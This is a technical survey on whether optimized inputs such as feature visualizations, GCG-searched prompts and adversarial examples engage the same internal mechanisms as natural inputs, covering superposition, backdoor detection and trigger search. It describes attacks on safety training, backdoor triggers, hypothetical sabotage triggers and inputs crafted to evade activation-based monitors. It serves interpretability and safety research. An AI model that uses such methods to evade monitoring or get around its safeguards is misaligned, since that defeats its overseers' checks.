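# Whether Optimized Inputs Engage the Same Mechanisms as Natural Inputs

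## Optimized inputs and what counts as the same mechanism

An optimized input is an image or text built by automatic search to strongly activate a chosen part of a neural network or make the network behave in a chosen way. Researchers have built such images since 2009, but the methods for text did not work as well until around 2023. Researchers use optimized inputs to learn what the parts of a network respond to, and to find inputs that trigger unwanted behaviour before anyone encounters them in use.

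Both uses assume that optimized inputs engage the same mechanisms as ordinary inputs. They may not, because a network can often reach the same result along several internal paths. An optimized input that takes the usual path is good evidence about how the network ordinarily works, but one that takes a different path may show something that never happens in ordinary use. Which path optimized inputs take is an empirical question, and it is hard to settle because people mean several different things by "the same mechanism".

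### Units, features and circuits

A neural network computes its output in layers. Every layer holds many small elements, called units, which take in numbers from the layer before, combine them and pass a number on. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, count as a unit either a single neuron or a single channel of an image network, that is, one filter that the network applies at every position in the picture. A neuron computes

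u(x) = ReLU(Wx + b),

where x is the list of incoming numbers, W holds the weights that the network learned in training, b is a constant, and ReLU replaces a negative result with zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as fur in a photograph or the fact that a text is in French. Sometimes a single unit carries a feature, but more often a feature corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted mix of many units' activations. These directions overlap because networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Researchers recover candidate directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features, called latents, out of a large set. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) regard latents as more precise targets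 than neurons because each latent ideally corresponds to one meaningful concept.

*Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Chris Olah and colleagues, defines a circuit as a computational subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) defines it in more detail: the nodes are neurons or directions, edges join nodes in adjacent layers, and the edge between directions n₁ and n₂ has strength n₁Wn₂ᵀ. In that paper's example from the image network InceptionV1, a feature for left-facing animals and a feature for right-facing animals both feed a feature for animal faces in the next layer.

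The target here is that animal-face feature, where "target" means the unit, direction or output that somebody wants to activate. The left-facing and right-facing features are among its upstream components, the parts of the network whose activity feeds the target. A photograph of a dog is a natural input because it resembles the data the network was trained on or will receive in use.

The definition of a circuit describes the connections between features. The input determines which of those connections carry a signal, since even a strong connection from an inactive feature contributes nothing. Two inputs can therefore activate the same target through different parts of the network, even though the weights are identical.

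### Building an image by gradient ascent

In training, an algorithm shows the network fixed images and adjusts the weights. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes image synthesis as the same business with the roles exchanged: the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The recipe in *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article by Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert whose method became standard, begins with random noise. The computer runs the noise through the network and reads off the target's activation. It then works backwards to the pixels and obtains the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, the rate at which the activation would rise if that pixel's value rose. It nudges all the pixels in that direction and repeats the cycle. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the nudge as

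x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x,

with x for the image, f(x) for the activation of the target and η for the step size. The loop stops after a set number of steps, or once the activation is high enough.

This procedure climbs to a local peak that depends on the starting noise. Nothing in the formula requires the image to look natural, and the procedure often produces fine-grained patterns that look like static to a person but still activate the unit strongly. Practitioners therefore add constraints.

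Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, optimized images for a network that predicts the activity of regions of the human brain. They represented each image by its spatial frequencies, mildly penalized total spectral energy, and ran 3,000 steps from each of five random starts. They also subtracted the average predicted activity of the rest of the cortex from the score. Maximizing the target region alone tended to give images that drove many regions at once, because the network's predictions for neighbouring regions rise and fall together.

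### Building a text by greedy coordinate search

Text can't be adjusted in tiny steps the way a pixel's brightness can. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog". Some earlier researchers optimized the continuous vectors that represent tokens inside the model and then rounded each vector to the nearest real token, but Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) point out in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* that the rounded text can produce a low activation.

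Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a way to attack the safety training of language models, stays among real tokens throughout. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, lay out the steps:

1. Write each token of a starting prompt as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the model's embedding matrix gives the same result as looking the token up, and a multiplication has a derivative where a look-up has none.
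2. Run the prompt through the model, read the target, and compute the gradient back to the one-hot vectors. The result is a table with a number for every vocabulary item in every slot.
3. For each slot, shortlist the k replacements that the gradient rates most promising.
4. Make a batch of candidate prompts, each with one slot changed to a token from its shortlist.
5. Run all the candidates through the model, keep the best, and go back to step 2.

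The table in step 2 is a first-order estimate. If a slot holds token u and the target's gradient there is g, then swapping in token v should change the target by about g_v − g_u. This would be accurate for a tiny change, but a swap is a large one, so the search depends heavily on the actual test in step 5. Cardoso and colleagues targeted SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and found that the swaps that raised the activation were spread almost evenly across the shortlist's ranking. A better rank hardly made an improvement more likely, although the biggest improvements did cluster near the top.

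The search's results also vary widely between runs. When Cardoso and colleagues restarted it from an identical prompt on a set of difficult latents, the final activations typically spanned a range equal to a fifth of the highest activation found in a text corpus. Thompson and colleagues used their own variant, which adds a reward for fluent text. Over sixty runs on one neuron with 12-token prompts, the highest activation per run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. So even if one optimized prompt works in the normal way, the next one for the same target may not.

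### Why anyone builds inputs, and why the route matters

An alternative to optimizing inputs is to run the network over a large corpus and list the passages that activate the target most. This takes less compute when surveying thousands of features, because one pass over the corpus serves all of them, but it misses rare triggers. Thompson and colleagues found that a neuron in the language model Pythia-12B responds to "for example" and "i.e.", and also to the misspelling "exmaple", which a scan would find only in a very large corpus. Their search also found combinations such as "i.e. for example", which activate the neuron more than either phrase alone. Even among prompts about as predictable as ordinary writing, the synthesized ones reached activations 1 to 1.5 units above the best from 500 million tokens of real text. Cardoso and colleagues add that a search can separate properties that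 occur together in a corpus, such as a topic and the language in which people usually discuss it.

Safety work is mainly interested in the rare triggers. Graham and colleagues want to find the contexts that make a model misbehave before anyone deploys it, without knowing in advance which contexts those are. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes failures that are too improbable to show up in random samples but can become much more likely once conditions change, such as a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Random testing is unlikely to find that trigger, but a search aimed at the misbehaviour might.

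What a researcher can conclude from a successful search depends on how the optimized input produces its effect inside the network. Geirhos and colleagues argue that a feature visualization, an image synthesized to show what a unit responds to, should pass through the network along a path similar to that of natural images if it is to explain how the network handles them. The same concern applies to safety, where the stakes are higher. If a search finds a string of gibberish that makes a model sabotage its work, the model has a real vulnerability that an attacker could exploit. But the string may not reveal which realistic situations lead to sabotage, and an engineer who blocks it may leave the realistic trigger untouched. Graham and colleagues fairly point out that a shortcut can still be informative about a feature if it shows that the feature fires on surface wording when everyone took it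 for a concept.

### Normal and abnormal reasons

There is a separate literature on the idea that the same behaviour can occur for a normal or an abnormal reason. Paul Christiano set out this idea in November 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems safe. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true.

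In Christiano's example, a model predicts what cameras pointed at a diamond in a vault will show. In all the cases that the researchers have studied, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. In a new case, the model again predicts a diamond on camera, but this time because a robber will tamper with the cameras. Christiano wants a method that can detect this change in the reason for the prediction by examining the model.

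Let f be a function that takes an input and returns a number, such as a model followed by a check on its output. Let D be a set of reference inputs on which f varies around its average E[f], and let x* be a new input. The question is how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from new ones. This is a question about how the input is processed, which can be normal even when the input is bizarre, or abnormal even when the input looks innocent. So if a search produces gibberish, that alone does not prove that the mechanism is abnormal.

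ARC also lists everyday examples in which the same output can arise in two ways. A model that writes that a character screams may represent the character as scared or as excited. A model that answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true may do so because of either one.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) apply the idea to working networks in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. Their introductory example is an image classifier with a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker has planted. The classifier can output "airplane" because the picture contains the features of an airplane or because it contains the attacker's trigger, a small checkerboard, and the label alone does not show which. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes the aim of this line of work as detecting when an episode deviates from the expected pattern, without a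 full account of the model's reasoning.

Christiano acknowledged that ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation, and the idea of a "normal reason" depends on one. Keenan and colleagues avoid needing that definition. They slightly perturb the network's weights many times and record how the loss (the training measure of error) changes on a test input and on a set of trusted inputs. If two inputs rely on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. On a standard set of image backdoors, the method scored 0.93 on a combined rating of defence quality, against 0.83 for the next best. It shows that two inputs depend on the network in similar ways, but it doesn't identify which parts they depend on.

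In terms of components, an optimized input works by the same mechanism as natural inputs when the upstream components that cause the target's activation on natural inputs also cause it on the optimized input. Here, a component causes the activation if removing its contribution lowers the activation. A shortcut is a way of activating the target that bypasses the components that cause its activation on natural inputs.

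### Four claims that people run together

When somebody reports that an optimized input "works like" a natural one, they may mean any of the following:

1. The network's output is the same.
2. The target's activation is the same.
3. The activations upstream of the target are similar.
4. The same upstream components cause the target's activation.

Each claim is more specific about the route than the one above it, and only the last is about mechanism in the sense just defined. The first two are the same when the target is an output.

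ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives a clear arithmetic example of the same output having different causes. The Fermat test for prime numbers takes a whole number n, picks a random smaller number r, and checks whether rⁿ leaves the remainder r when divided by n. Every prime passes for every r, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each of which is one less than a factor of 561. A prime passes for a much simpler reason, which is that its only prime factor is itself.

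Carmichael numbers are so scarce that random testing almost never turns one up. But ARC's post points out that a search for a number that passes the test and also has some property rare among primes and common among composites may well return a Carmichael number. Optimizing an input is also a form of selection, so it can fill the results with a kind of case that hardly ever occurs by chance.

Graham and colleagues saw a version of this in language. In one of their tasks, a story describes a politician proposing a healthcare plan, and the search must rewrite one sentence so that the model predicts economists will find the plan "rash" instead of "sound". The search produced a sentence full of references to shingles, fever and headache. The prediction shifted as intended, apparently because "rash" now meant a skin complaint.

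Optimizing an input to activate a chosen latent specifies which latent should be active, but not what should activate it. Cardoso and colleagues argue that this kind of search achieves "mechanistic specificity by construction" because its target is an exact place in the model, whereas an attack on the model's behaviour can succeed in several ways, for example by suppressing the features that produce refusals and hijacking attention at the same time. A successful search does activate the chosen latent, though other latents may well be active too. It leaves open whether the upstream mechanism that activated the latent is the same one that natural inputs engage.

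Geirhos and colleagues showed that natural and synthesized images can activate the same unit through different paths. They added a unit, A, to an image network and connected it to an existing unit for feathers, an existing unit for donuts, and a small classifier that distinguishes natural images from synthesized ones. The classifier shuts off the donut path for natural images, so A responds to feathers. It shuts off the feather path for synthesized images, so using gradients to optimize an image for A produces a donut. When they did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on the ImageNet test fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. Because they designed the network to behave this way, the result shows that such a split is possible, but not how often it occurs in ordinary networks.

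High activation is no better evidence of a shared mechanism than equal activation is. Bladon and Bent's best image for the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, reached a predicted activation of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 that a portrait photograph produced. Eyes, noses and jawlines appeared in the images from all five starts, but Bladon and Bent warn that the network is not treating the image as a face "in any everyday sense". A colour version scored almost the same, 0.343, but they attribute part of its score to a fine texture laid over the face, which could not be detected from the activation alone.

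Comparing upstream activations is a better test of whether two inputs engage the same mechanism, because it covers the steps that lead to the target. But a component can be active without contributing to the target, and most units in a layer may have no effect on it. Keenan and colleagues also cite attacks in which an adversary deliberately crafts inputs that trigger harmful behaviour while internal activations look normal. They designed their own method to avoid comparing activations for this reason.

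### A unit with two routes

An invented unit makes the differences countable. It simplifies the Pythia neuron that responds to "for example" and "i.e.". Let

T = ReLU(a + b + 0.2s − 0.5),

where a is 1 if the text contains "for example" and 0 if it does not, b does the same for "i.e.", and s is the sum of many weak detectors for unrelated things. In ordinary text s stays near zero. To test the route, set a and b to zero inside the network, leave everything else alone, and compute T again.

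| Text | a | b | s | T | T without a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose with "for example" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both phrases together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Neither phrase, many weak detectors | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "For example" plus many weak detectors | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

T is the same on the ordinary prose and the text with neither phrase, so anything later layers compute from T alone is also the same. Removing a and b reduces T to zero on the prose but leaves it unchanged on the other text, where T is produced through a shortcut that bypasses a and b.

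A measure of upstream similarity could easily miss this. Suppose the layer below T has 1,000 units: a, b, fifty weak detectors, and 948 others that track grammar and topic and have no connection to T. Those 948 units each have an activation of 1 on both texts, and each weak detector has an activation of 0.1 on the shortcut text, so s = 5. The cosine similarity between the layer's activations on the two texts is then 0.999, where 1 means the two sets of activations are exactly proportional. The layer's activations are almost identical overall, even though entirely different units activate T on each text.

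The comparison can fail the other way too. If the text with both phrases is otherwise gibberish, the 948 unconnected units may have very different values than they do on ordinary prose. The similarity will then be low, even though a and b alone still produce the result, so low similarity over a whole layer doesn't prove a shortcut.

Whether an optimized input engages the same mechanism as natural ones has three possible answers. It may use the same components in their usual pattern, as a synthesized sentence with a plain "for example" would. It may use the same components in an unusual combination, as with both phrases at once. Or it may use different components, as when the weak detectors push T over its threshold. Real inputs can also fall in between. On the last text in the table, T reaches 1.5, the same value as with both phrases, but removing a and b leaves a third of that.

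Such shares require careful interpretation because the threshold makes the contributions depend on one another. If a misspelt "exmaple" gives a = 0.5 in a text where s = 2.5, T is again 0.5. Removing either a or s reduces T to zero, so each looks responsible for the whole activation. A researcher who removed only a would therefore report a normal mechanism.

Opinions will differ about the unusual combination. Thompson and colleagues suspect that their prompt containing "example f.ie." attacked the circuitry that responds to "example" and to "i.e.", which would make it an unusual combination. Such a prompt should satisfy someone who wants to know what T detects, because it contains both things T responds to, but it is less useful for predicting how T behaves in use, because a value of 1.5 may never occur in ordinary writing. ARC ran into the same difficulty with the diamond. If the reference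 cases include no attempted robberies, a clever defence against a robber is also a new reason for the diamond to appear safe. A detector of abnormal reasons may then flag the defence along with the tampering, even though the diamond never left the vault.

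## How overlapping features make shortcuts possible

The invented unit T had a shortcut because its formula gave a small weight to each of many unrelated detectors. A trained network can acquire weights like that without anyone intending it. One reason is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions, so some features must overlap. Activity in one feature then adds a false signal, called interference, to the reading of another.

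### What a unit reads

Suppose that each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1, and that aᵢ is the strength with which it is active on some input. The layer's activations then form the hidden vector

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

A later unit that looks for feature j takes the dot product of h with vⱼ. For two directions of length 1, the dot product measures their overlap: it is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if they point away from each other. Multiplying out the sum gives the formula that Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, take as their starting point:

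vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

The first term is the strength of feature j. The sum is the interference from the other active features, each of which contributes its strength times its overlap with j.

If a layer holds d features in m dimensions, geometry forces at least one pair to overlap by at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews this result, known as the Welch bound. The minimum is about 0.095 for 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, and it shrinks as layers grow. The language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens from a vector of 4,096 numbers. This forces an overlap of only about 0.015, though the overlaps a network learns can be much larger.

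*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why a network can work despite interference between overlapping features. The features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive on most inputs, so few of them interfere at any one time. A negative bias can then filter out the little interference that remains by pushing small readings below zero, where the ReLU removes them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) points out that this filter works only while the total interference stays small. Someone who chooses the input can add up many tiny contributions until they exceed the bias.

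### A worked example

Suppose a group of other features each overlap the target feature by 0.1, and the unit reading the target feature has a bias of −0.3. The unit's output is then ReLU(vⱼ·h − 0.3).

| Input | Target feature | Other features | Reading | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real trigger | 1 | none | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Unrelated natural input | 0 | 3 at strength 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 100 at strength 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
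| Mixture | 0.71 | 100 at strength 0.07 | 1.41 | 1.11 |

Three unrelated features, all fully active, contribute 0.1 each. The bias cancels their total of 0.3, so the unit outputs zero. A hundred unrelated features at a strength of 0.1 contribute only 0.01 each, but their total is 1.0, and the unit outputs 0.7, the same as for its real trigger, even though the target feature is absent. Setting the target feature's activation, aⱼ, to zero inside the network would reduce the unit's output to zero on the real trigger but would not change it on the shortcut.

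Small overlaps hardly ever add up to a large reading by chance. If overlaps of +0.1 and −0.1 are equally common, a hundred features picked at random and set to 0.1 mostly cancel out, leaving interference of around 0.1, positive or negative. To get 1.0, all hundred must overlap the target positively. The gradient identifies such features immediately, because the derivative of the reading with respect to aᵢ is the overlap itself, vⱼ·vᵢ.

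The shortcut is also no larger than the real trigger. If the size of an input is the sum of its squared feature strengths, the real trigger has size 1 and the shortcut has size 100 × 0.01 = 1. The three fully active features have size 3 and no effect. An input of fixed size can produce strong interference by weakly activating many overlapping features, which natural inputs rarely do.

The shortcut leaves a trace, because a hundred features are weakly active where a natural input would have a few strong ones. The hidden vector is also usually longer. Each of the hundred directions has a part of length 0.1 along the target and a remainder that points elsewhere. If the remainders are at right angles to one another, they add up to a vector of length 0.995. Combined with the 1.0 along the target, this gives a total length of about 1.4, compared with 1 for the real trigger alone.

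But there is no extra length if the hundred directions are exactly at right angles to one another, because their combination must then equal vⱼ. The hidden vector is identical to the one the real trigger produces, so later layers process both in the same way. Only the components that wrote those features into the layer would differ. Shi and colleagues give a smaller example, with three features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane. If all three are equally active, they cancel, and the layer's state is the same as when none is active.

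However, nothing in the search penalizes using the real trigger. In this example, the input with the highest reading for a budget of 1 is the mixture in the last row of the table, which gets half of its reading from the target feature and half from interference. In general, the best input under this budget sets each feature in proportion to its overlap with the target. The target feature's share of the reading is then 1 divided by the sum of all the squared overlaps, including its overlap of 1 with itself. This share equals what Elhage and colleagues call the feature's dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself. With 1,000 features spread evenly over 100 dimensions, the share is a tenth. So the more tightly a layer packs its features, the more of an optimized input's reading should come from interference.

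That calculation assumes that the search can set every feature separately, with equal ease, and to negative as well as positive values. A search over pixels or words cannot do this. A word that activates one useful feature also activates others, some of which lower the reading. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how far real searches exploit interference.

### Attacks on small networks

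Nearly all the experiments concern adversarial examples, which are natural inputs that a search has altered slightly to make a network err. A search that may change each pixel only a little cannot add a recognizable dog to a photograph of a truck, so it has to use whatever else changes the output. A search that starts from noise can change the pixels enough to produce the dog. Adversarial examples may therefore overstate how much a less restricted search relies on shortcuts.

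Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct it. Without superposition, the reconstructed first feature depends on the inputs with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), and each small ε lets an attacker alter the reconstructed first feature by changing a different input. Networks represent more features when the features are sparser, so the researchers could vary the amount of superposition by changing sparsity. They attacked each network with changes of up to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

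Gradient descent had trouble finding these attacks in the sparsest networks, because the output units were below their thresholds 99 per cent of the time and gave no gradient, so the researchers computed the best attacks directly from the weights. A shortcut can therefore exist even when a gradient search can't find it. The researchers were hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks is explained by superposition.

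Gorton and Lewis, of the interpretability company Goodfire, repeated the experiment with 100 features, 20 hidden units and a one-step gradient attack, adding a little noise to get around the silent units. Across 30 networks trained at different levels of sparsity, vulnerability again rose with superposition, but it dipped markedly where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. They don't explain the dip, but it fits the arithmetic above. When two features point in opposite directions, activating one lowers the reading of the other, and the ReLU removes the negative result.

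Changing the sparsity also changes the data on which the networks are tested, so the researchers tried the reverse intervention by training new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, a standard defence called adversarial training. These networks were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks examined for overlap, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the undefended network as in the defended one. Clean inputs to the undefended network activated a few features that barely interfered with each other, while attacked inputs activated many features that did interfere.

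Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which the correct answer can always be computed. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network must pass this evidence through m dimensions, where m is smaller than k. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one. This rules out attacks that add enough genuine evidence for another class to make that class correct.

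If Wₑ is the matrix that maps the input into the hidden layer, and w_s and w_t are the directions along which the network reads the original class and the attacker's class, then the small change that does most to favour the attacker's class is

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).

The attack changes the evidence for each class in proportion to how much that class's direction overlaps with the difference between the directions of the two classes being confused. This can raise or lower the evidence for classes that aren't involved in the mistake. Attacks found by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps within a size limit, matched the formula with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random directions had a similarity of 0.00.

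This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient that the attack follows. Shi and colleagues make the related objection that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability. Two other tests by Stevinson and colleagues are more informative. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network gave each class a direction at right angles to the others, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When they forced a single class to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs. This is what we would expect if the attacks were using the overlaps.

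They also tested whether an attack on one network works on another trained from a different random start. When the inputs were uncorrelated, each network arranged its classes differently and 5 per cent of attacks carried over. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised this to 33 per cent. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98 per cent of attacks carried over. So an input that works on several networks can still depend on interference, if the networks learned similar overlaps from similar data.

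### Attacks on larger networks

The evidence from large networks is indirect because nobody can directly list their true features. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on four stages of ResNet18, an image classifier, in versions that other researchers had adversarially trained to different degrees. With a fixed number of active latents, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because more densely packed features should be harder to separate. Shi and colleagues reply that other differences between the networks could also affect reconstruction, and that nobody has ruled these out.

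If attacks work through interference, they should activate many features where few are normally active. Measurements over 100,000 images fit this prediction. The average number of active latents in the last stage was 126 on clean images and 351 on images attacked with PGD. In the stage before, it rose from 73 to 101. A cruder attack that takes a single gradient step left the last stage almost unchanged, at 128, so repeated optimization seems to matter. The count alone can't establish interference, because an SAE trained on natural images might also spread any unfamiliar activation over many latents.

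Stevinson and colleagues looked for geometric evidence of interference between features in vision transformers, a common type of image network. They placed a narrow layer just before the final classification. For each successful attack, they measured how much each class's direction overlapped with the direction of the attack, and compared this with how far the change in the pixels pushed towards that class. They left out the original class and the attacker's target class, for which the two measurements would have agreed trivially. In one case, a change that made the network mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted.

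For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation between the two measures was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 0.61 at 20 dimensions to 0.34 at 100. The clearest results therefore come from severely constrained networks. The two-dimensional one classified only 59 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 89 per cent for the ten-dimensional one. But training can also constrain a network that has no narrow layer. In one such network, stronger weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

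These experiments measure overlaps between output classes, whose directions anyone can read from the weights. They do not trace an attack through the features of the intermediate layers, where most feature visualization targets are. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

There is less evidence for language models. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) shows that when an experimenter changes one feature in a language model, the change spills over into features whose directions are not at right angles to it, and that reducing the overlaps makes such interventions more reliable. The paper leaves open whether this would also make a model harder to attack. Spillover from an intervention on the activations does not show that a prompt can exploit the same overlaps, because a prompt search can only choose whole tokens.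 If the overlaps were all near the minimum of 0.015, the search would need about 650 features, each at a strength of 0.1, to imitate a fully active target. Larger overlaps would make this much easier.

### Whether adversarial training removes superposition

If superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should make it store fewer features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this on several kinds of image network and found that whether it happens depends on the network and the task. To count the effective features, they trained an SAE on each layer, computed each latent's share of the total activation, and took the exponential of the entropy of those shares. Ten latents with equal shares count as ten features, but the count drops to little more than one if a single latent accounts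 for nearly all the activation.

Adversarial training increased the number of effective features up to twofold on tasks with two classes, but could reduce it by as much as 60 per cent on tasks with ten. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while late layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add features that help them resist attacks, and that networks without it must drop some.

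This result contradicts the simple prediction and is in some tension with Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 result, although the two teams used different images and different proxies for superposition. Both proxies depend on how well an SAE captures the network. The result is weaker evidence against the idea that attacks use interference, because the formula for a unit's reading includes the overlaps and the activations but not the number of features. A network could store more features and still be more robust if the features an attacker can easily activate overlapped less with the ones that matter. Gorton and Lewis found tentative evidence of this in their small networks, where adversarially trained ones were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest.

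Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, examined which features a network drops when adversarial training reduces their number. Using the same 100 features and 20 dimensions, he multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. A normally trained network kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels. The weak features represent patterns that are useful but easily disrupted, so on this account adversarial training discards brittle features first, and superposition falls because the network has fewer features to store.

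The result follows partly from the set-up. The weak features are thirty times fainter than the strong ones, so an attack of moderate size overwhelms them, and they contribute little to the score anyway. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels at which adversarial training consistently dropped more features. Still, the experiment offers a link to an older explanation of adversarial examples, in which brittle features are the main cause.

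### Patterns that natural inputs also contain

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks work because networks rely on real but fragile patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With the two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed small change to every input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. It helps on ordinary images, but a change too small for a person to notice can reverse it.

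In their main experiment, they chose a new class for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image slightly so that a trained network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, since an image labelled "cat" may still look like a dog. They then trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

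The new network classified 63.3 per cent of the test images correctly when the new classes were random, compared with 95.3 per cent for normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still classified 43.7 per cent correctly. It should have learned nothing useful about real cats from meaningless noise, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in natural images of the new class.

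The same idea explains why attacks carry over between networks, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar fragile patterns. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the relabelled images, the kinds that learned most from those images were also most easily fooled by attacks made for the original network.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes fragile features that are entangled with visible, meaningful patterns from ones that respond to artefacts of the dataset. An optimized change that looks like noise may therefore act on an entangled feature, which is related to something a person would recognize.

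The account does not cover every attack either. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network cannot learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots that are specific to one set of weights and do not depend on patterns in the data.

### What each explanation implies about the route

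According to the interference account, an optimized input can activate a target through features that contribute almost nothing when a natural input activates it. In that case, removing the components that detect the real trigger should leave much of the activation in place. Many upstream features should be weakly active, and the target's own feature should be less active than the target's measured activation suggests.

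On Ilyas and colleagues' account, optimized inputs use components that natural inputs also use. A photograph of a cat activates the "cat" output through its ears and whiskers and also through faint textures that nobody notices, while the optimized input supplies only the textures. This is the case of familiar components in an unusual combination, not a shortcut. Removing every component that contributes to the target output on natural inputs should stop it from activating on both kinds of input.

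Both explanations can also be true of the same input. Stevinson and colleagues found that classes which share visual features, such as cats and dogs, have overlapping directions. If features overlap because they tend to occur together, the interfering features are evidence for the target, and a new network could learn from them. Gorton and Lewis give roughly this explanation of the relabelling experiment. Shi and colleagues describe small networks in which correlated features help to reconstruct one another, so the overlap helps the network process natural inputs. Whether an overlapping feature belongs to the normal mechanism then depends on how much it contributes when the real trigger is present.

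This makes tests that remove components easy to misread. If a researcher disables the detectors for ears and whiskers and the optimized image still activates "cat", the cause could be a shortcut through interference, or it could be the faint textures, which are part of how the network recognizes real cats. To tell which, the researcher has to find what is still activating "cat" and then disable it on photographs of cats as well.

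## Judging optimized text by its perplexity

Tests that disable components take time and need access to the network's internals, so most researchers who optimize text first check how probable the text is, usually by measuring its perplexity. Gibberish looks suspect because the training data contained little like it, while a prompt that resembles ordinary writing seems more likely to engage the same mechanisms as natural text. Several methods now include perplexity in the search itself.

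### Cross-entropy and perplexity

A language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surprise of a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token that the model was certain of has a surprise of zero. The cross-entropy of a text is the average surprise of its n tokens,

H = −(1/n) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁),

and its perplexity is eᴴ.

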